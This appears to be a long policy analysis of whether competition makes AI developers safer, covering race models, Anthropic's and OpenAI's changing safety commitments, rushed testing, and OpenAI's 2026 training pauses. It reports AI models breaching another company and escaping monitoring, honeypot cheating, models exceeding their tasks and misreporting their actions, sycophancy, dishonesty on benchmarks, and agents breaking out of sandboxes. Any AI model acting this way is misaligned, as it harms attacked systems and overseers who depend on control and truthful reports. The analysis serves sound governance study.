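|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.28 |

A safe firm earns more than an unsafe rival once *p* exceeds 0.375, but it would earn even more by cutting safety too unless *p* is above about 0.43. At 0.4, for example, the safe firm earns 1.56 and its rival 1.44, but the safe firm would have earned 1.68 if it had also cut safety. If the rival is safe, a firm does better by being safe only when *p* is above about 0.58. Between 0.43 and 0.58, one firm does best by being safe and the other by being unsafe, because the safe firm profits when buyers leave its rival.

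As in the experiment, the full race adds a large final prize and the risk of a setback for unsafe play. Firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If the race is short and the prize is far larger than the earnings along the way, losing a round's sales hardly matters, so the chance of discovery no longer affects the result. Safe behavior then spreads only if a firm that always ignores safety has more than a 78% chance of a setback, or more than 94% with five firms. In a very long race, where sales matter more than the prize, the chance of discovery can be enough by itself to make safe behavior spread. With the numbers above and no risk of setbacks, safe firms tend to displace unsafe ones once *p* exceeds about 0.49.

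The argument that competition makes developers safer is stronger when leads are short-lived, as they have been so far, than in a race to build a decisive system. A developer that believes it is close to such a system has less reason to worry about losing customers for a few months.

Firms have even less incentive to be safe when one firm's setback also harms its rival. Han and colleagues consider a firm that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a long race where unsafe behavior is never discovered, this strategy tends to displace constant unsafe behavior if the risk of a setback is above 25% and the setback hits only the unsafe firm. If it also wipes out the safe rival's earnings, the threshold rises to 50%, because being careful no longer protects a firm from its rival's setback.

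The model also assumes that an exposed firm loses all its sales for a round, which is a severe penalty. If the firm lost only half, it would earn 1.2 against a safe rival even if discovery were certain, compared with 1 for being safe.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that buyers may be even more forgiving. After its models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Yet OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the quarter when the breach became public. It might have earned more without the incident, but its customers did not desert it the way buyers do in the model. The lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than lost sales.

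There is little direct evidence that buyers choose models for their safety. Many consumers moved to Claude in March 2026, but this was during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell how they would respond to a poor safety test result.

Rivals can help buyers learn about a model's faults, since they have the expertise to spot them and a reason to publicize them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found worrying behavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly around misuse, but judged two other OpenAI models at least as well aligned as its own. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to get around their safeguards. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, so it doesn't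 show that they would expose each other's faults uninvited.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from safety tests beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An outsider may find it easier to discover that a developer skipped a promised test than to discover whether its model is dangerous. The prospect of being caught could deter a developer from risking a catastrophe, but only if buyers punish it before anyone is hurt. A single buyer has little reason to do so by giving up a better or cheaper model, because its own purchase barely changes a risk that everyone shares.

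### Whether a leader can raise the standard

Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards. It published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and said in a later version that it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies. When Anthropic announced the third version in February 2026, it said that this had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Some companies had also introduced filters similar to Anthropic's, which screen users' requests and the model's answers to guard against biological weapons.

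*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks, which supports the claim that frameworks spread. But adopting one after Anthropic did doesn't prove that these companies were copying a competitor. More than 16 companies promised safety plans ahead of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Anthropic's statement on the summit, so pressure from governments may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example. The two counts also suggest that some companies made the promise without publishing a comparable framework, although the two sources may define a framework differently.

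*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), offers some theoretical support for the idea that a few firms can influence the rest. It puts Han and colleagues' game on a network, so that each firm competes only with those it is connected to. Little changes if all firms have the same number of connections, but if a few have far more than the others, unsafe behavior becomes much less common, and persuading that minority to be safe could shift the whole population. However, firms in such a model gain influence by succeeding, so a leader that loses money by being careful gives the others no reason to follow.

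In the clearest recent case of one developer matching another, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

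OpenAI delivered a narrower program than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

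Anthropic's own version has a weakness too. Its first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

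Rivalry may not be the main reason OpenAI went ahead. The company linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other companies had signed in September. The accord is voluntary and includes a pledge to use outside evaluators. But Altman made his promise before the accord, in response to a competitor's announcement. Matching a rival's announcement is easier than matching its safeguards, and outsiders have trouble telling which one a company has done until the details appear.

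The race to the top can apply to catastrophic harms, unlike the arguments about customers and accidents. Filters against biological weapons protect people who never buy the product, and a developer may copy a competitor's filters to satisfy its staff or head off regulation. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks have also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law can bind companies that would never have followed a competitor's example.

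The cost of safeguards limits how much competition can make developers safer. Anthropic says that it could afford its filters and related safeguards without waiting for anyone else, but that stronger ones may be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting a model's trained parameters from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act once a model reached a dangerous threshold. But its tests for biological weapons knowledge could not establish whether the risk was low or high, so it had a weak case for asking competitors to accept the same costs.

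## How have written safety commitments changed as rivals moved?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay a model only when it is well ahead of its competitors, or when every competitor close to it can show that it is being careful. OpenAI announced its own clause about rivals in April 2025.

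### The original promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level paired certain dangerous abilities with required precautions. A model reached level 3, for instance, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could take the precautions required for their level. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

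Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to warn the company when a model's abilities were slightly below the level that worried it. If a model triggered the warning before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock away its parameters and consider deleting them.

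In a footnote, Anthropic said it measured a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a race to the bottom. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when it might loosen its limits substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

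Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but loosened the testing behind it. Anthropic extended the interval between full tests to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had favored frequent tests over thorough ones. It also gave up its fixed safety margin, because nobody could predict precisely enough how far a model was from a threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it had built models at the current one.

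By May 2025, the policy had a footnote with the opposite effect from the one in 2023. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The policy's change log does not record when Anthropic added the footnote.

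### What replaced the promise

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. For each dangerous ability, version 3.0 lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Version 3.0 set this threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that its own employees and even the best-equipped states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of the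 model's behavior, and public reports on all of this. In 2023 it had promised to stop until it had the necessary protection, but it now promises to work toward that protection and report its progress.

Anthropic sets many of its targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for getting past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outside participants in its bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. A developer can make real progress this way, but it chooses its own goals, and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop.

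The new policy is stricter in other respects. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. If a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

### How a lead enters the rule

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps the promise to delay in two situations, both involving models above the automated-research threshold.

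Anthropic counts as being in the lead if it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In that case, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can already make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

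Neither promise to delay applies if several developers are nearly level and one of them can't show that it is being careful. A close race is also the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The leader in that model gives up its lead for safety but won't fall behind, which is roughly what Anthropic now promises to do.

Doubt about competitors also weakens both promises, because neither applies unless Anthropic has good evidence about those competitors. One secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match its competitors. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of proving that it is careful, the chance that all four will do so is only about 41%.

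Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July, includes a nonbinding statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

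### OpenAI's clause and other developers

OpenAI's clause, as quoted in the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

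OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and such forecasts can be wrong. OpenAI also has to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to, which Anthropic's footnote did not require. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

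The two clauses could also have triggered each other. If Anthropic had used its footnote to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, that release might have given OpenAI grounds to use its clause.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" might exclude a danger that a competitor's model already posed.

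The table compares the clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of Anthropic's policy.

| Developer and date | Situation | What the developer may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Loosen its limits substantially | The board, after consulting the trust and governments |
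| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, on four conditions | OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and a close rival can't show that it is careful | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide standard | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the case |

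OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026 in response to its own models rather than a dangerous release by a rival. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models and early evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The first changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need, according to Constantin. Constantin also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by mid-November, so it is unclear whether the clause about rivals will survive.

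### Does one more unsafe model make a difference?

Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's third condition rely on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's own models add little danger because other developers' models pose much the same danger anyway.

The argument is strongest when a rival has already published a dangerous open-weight model. Nobody can recall it, and people turned away by a more careful developer can use it instead. Suppose such a model creates a 10% risk that criminals will cause a catastrophe. If those criminals would use whichever model they could get, a second unprotected model leaves the risk at about 10%.

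The argument that a rival's carelessness excuses one's own is much weaker if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, because one model can escape whether or not another does. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the combined risk is 19%, nine percentage points more than with one model alone.

Even for misuse, the argument assumes that the rival's decision does not depend on one's own. Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to drop their safeguards. The same criminals would use either model, so the risk of catastrophe is 10% if at least one developer drops its safeguards and zero if neither does. A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will drop them. If A keeps its own safeguards, the expected risk is 9%, and if it drops them, the risk is 10%. A concludes that dropping them would add only one percentage point.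 B reasons the same way, so both drop their safeguards, and together they raise the risk from zero to 10%.

Now suppose that B is 90% likely to drop its safeguards if A does, but only 40% likely if A keeps its own. The expected risk if A keeps its safeguards is then 4%, and dropping them adds six percentage points instead of one. How much risk A adds depends on how B would respond, which A can't observe in advance.

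There is some reason to think developers respond to each other. Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to respond to unsafe play by playing unsafely themselves. Anthropic says other companies introduced filters like its own after it did, and it still counts setting an example among its ways of improving safety across the industry. If rivals copy its precautions, they may also follow when it drops them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices and is not a fixed, random chance. But marginal risk analysis treats rivals' contribution to that risk as fixed.

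Restraint could also increase the total risk if a careful developer paused and a careless one took its customers and its place at the front. Anthropic makes this argument in version 3.0. The argument supports staying in the race better than it supports weakening safeguards, since a developer can often keep competing without weakening them. Like the case for restraint, it depends on a prediction about rivals.

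### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem, which GovAI also identifies as the main justification. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protection, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected competitors to do.

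Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far this amounted to breaking its promises. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

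*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, gives a more detailed defense. According to the post, Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

The documents only partly support this defense. Version 2.2 did contain such a warning, but in 2023 Anthropic reserved only a general right to update the policy and an exception for emergencies like the one involving a rogue state. It also said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Someone who relied on the 2023 text had little reason to expect ordinary commercial competition to end the promise.

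Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether developers had ever promised to pause even if others did not. One quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as containing an unstated exception for when other groups were not delaying, but noted that the same piece included a warning that commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

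Competition was one possible cause of the change. Another was that Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to measure. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It has since rewritten its threshold for automated research twice, and in July it said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

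These problems help explain why Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for each future level, an approach it now calls too rigid. But they don't explain why its promises to delay depend on competitors. A company unsure how dangerous its model is can still promise to wait until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic promises this when it is in the lead.

The old promise was also becoming harder to keep. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed protection from theft by state hackers. RAND considers such protection impossible at present against the most capable of them, so keeping the promise could have meant a very long pause. Version 3.0 moves comparable security into the industry-wide recommendations. The difficulty of keeping the promise is hard to separate from competition, because a developer loses more to its rivals the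 longer it has to stop.

There is less evidence that government pressure caused the rewrite. The new policy took effect during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so a connection is possible. But version 3.0 contains no concession on military use, and Anthropic keeps its rules for customers in a separate Usage Policy. Anthropic had also set at least one of the new roadmap goals five days before the policy took effect, so the rewrite was probably not a last-minute response to a demand.

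The text better supports a lack of government action as the explanation. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be to have outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. No such system existed, and Anthropic was unwilling to follow the recommendations without one. Competition is therefore the most likely reason its promise to delay now depends on having a lead, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account.

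### Has anyone used a clause about rivals?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any adjustment, so if it had made one and followed its own rules, the public would know. A 2025 footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards, but Anthropic replaced the whole policy instead.

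Anthropic has less need to invoke an exception under the new policy, because its promise to delay applies only if it believes it has a significant lead. It doesn't have to announce when the promise doesn't apply. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. If it also considers the risk from the whole industry high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision.

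These rules may already apply. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. The article also reports that Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute accuse the company of racing toward AI that can build itself. If Anthropic activated the part on automated research, its promises about competitors now cover at least one of its models, and it has to decide whether any rival is close behind.

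A developer can also avoid a safeguard by interpreting its own rules narrowly, without mentioning rivals. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly operated on their own for days.

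## Has competition shortened testing and hastened releases?

A developer can rush the tests its written rules require without changing the rules. Insiders have described rushed testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, however, despite having close rivals, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and shelved another model a few weeks before its planned launch. An account of how competition affects developers' conduct has to fit both the rushed testing and these later decisions.

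### Rushed tests at OpenAI

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. The following spring it prepared to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The Post also reported that the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

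OpenAI compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A member of its preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks, told the Post that the schedule had squeezed the tests and that the company was rethinking its approach. An anonymous source quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

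This is good evidence that testing was rushed, since the spokesman defended the quality of the tests but did not deny the pressure. It is weaker evidence that rivals caused the rush. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so Google may have influenced the date. But companies without close rivals also set launch dates and then rush work to meet them.

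A year later, insiders did name rivals, saying that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers were given six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the new approach reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

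The model being tested was o3. OpenAI released it five days after the newspaper's report and about three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contrast with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's capability index suggests that it was an unusually large advance and that OpenAI was well ahead. GPT-4's six months of testing could reflect either, since a large advance needs more testing and a large lead leaves more time for it. However, the sources in 2025 also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, which counts against the most innocent explanation, that better tools let OpenAI do the same work faster.

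The 2024 and 2025 reports rely on anonymous sources. Employees unhappy about a launch are also more likely to talk to a journalist than those who thought the tests were adequate. Sworn testimony or an internal message giving a rival as the reason for a launch date would be much stronger evidence.

More testing time would not have prevented every failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had discussed this risk for some time but had no specific test for it before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The brief treats the release as premature, but another month of the same tests could have missed the problem too, because none of them measured it.

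### Missing and disputed safety tests

Other developers have released models without publishing the tests that their own rules seemed to require. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further tests and that they showed the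 model to be safe.

The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public had access to a new model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one. Publishing the documentation first might have delayed the Deep Think update by only about a week.

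In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The company may have made the model more honest until it passed, which was the rule's purpose, or it may have just tuned the model to score better on the test.

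OpenAI argued that it could release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards because the model had not shown that it could work independently for long periods. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Google, xAI and OpenAI each interpreted its rules in the way that allowed its launch to go ahead. Pressure from rivals could explain that, but so could the ordinary wish to start selling a finished product.

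Competition can also affect how a developer judges its test results. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. He added that he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. His account comes from a named insider, but it describes an incentive rather than a particular test that Anthropic misjudged.

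A safety report can also appear on time and still need correcting. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. Two days earlier, it had published the results of a "honeypot" test, which gives a model a very hard task and an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the honeypot test related to Astra's training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

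### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI began to slow down after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, would reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

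On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. The pause had already ended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, but the largest planned training run remained on hold.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September, during that pause, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

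| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Trigger | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| Its largest planned training run | The same events | 28 August |
| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Astra's hacking ability | Release began on 3 September |
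| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorized internet access | After 11 days, on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

On 1 September, OpenAI said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. It had never announced a release date for Astra, so the length of the delay to Astra's release is unknown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to go through a voluntary federal review, which may also have affected the timing of their releases.

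GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

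These faults would also bother customers, because a business that hands work to a model doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport the result. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore shows that OpenAI would delay a flagship model that its customers might have disliked. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model worked well for customers but endangered other people. The August delay of Astra is better evidence of that, because hacking ability mostly threatens people other than the user.

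OpenAI kept selling models despite these pauses, since a developer can stop training for a few weeks and still have finished models to release. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days after the second pause began. On 29 September, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having nearly Astra's abilities at one-fifth of the price. In October it introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide and released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

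The delay to the flagship was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

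### Why OpenAI slowed down

In the simplest models of a race, a developer without a clear lead shouldn't pause alone. OpenAI paused even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue in August and some of its shareholders were disappointed with its growth, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

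After the breach, OpenAI had more to lose by carrying on. Its models had attacked another company, and a second incident could have brought more lawsuits or new regulation.

OpenAI also risked losing staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people in safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and some researchers care whether their employer is careful, so competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to slow down.

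Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic initially said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or been less willing to lose time, and its statement is consistent with both explanations.

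Yicai quoted online commenters who suspected that OpenAI's slowdown was marketing or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and noted that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders of its work on different risks all reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

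Outsiders can check part of the September work. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found ways to reach the internet. Their work also led the company to a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Updated versions of Brotli and a record of the flaw have since been published, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This public evidence makes it unlikely that the pause was only for show.

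Other repairs are harder to confirm. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

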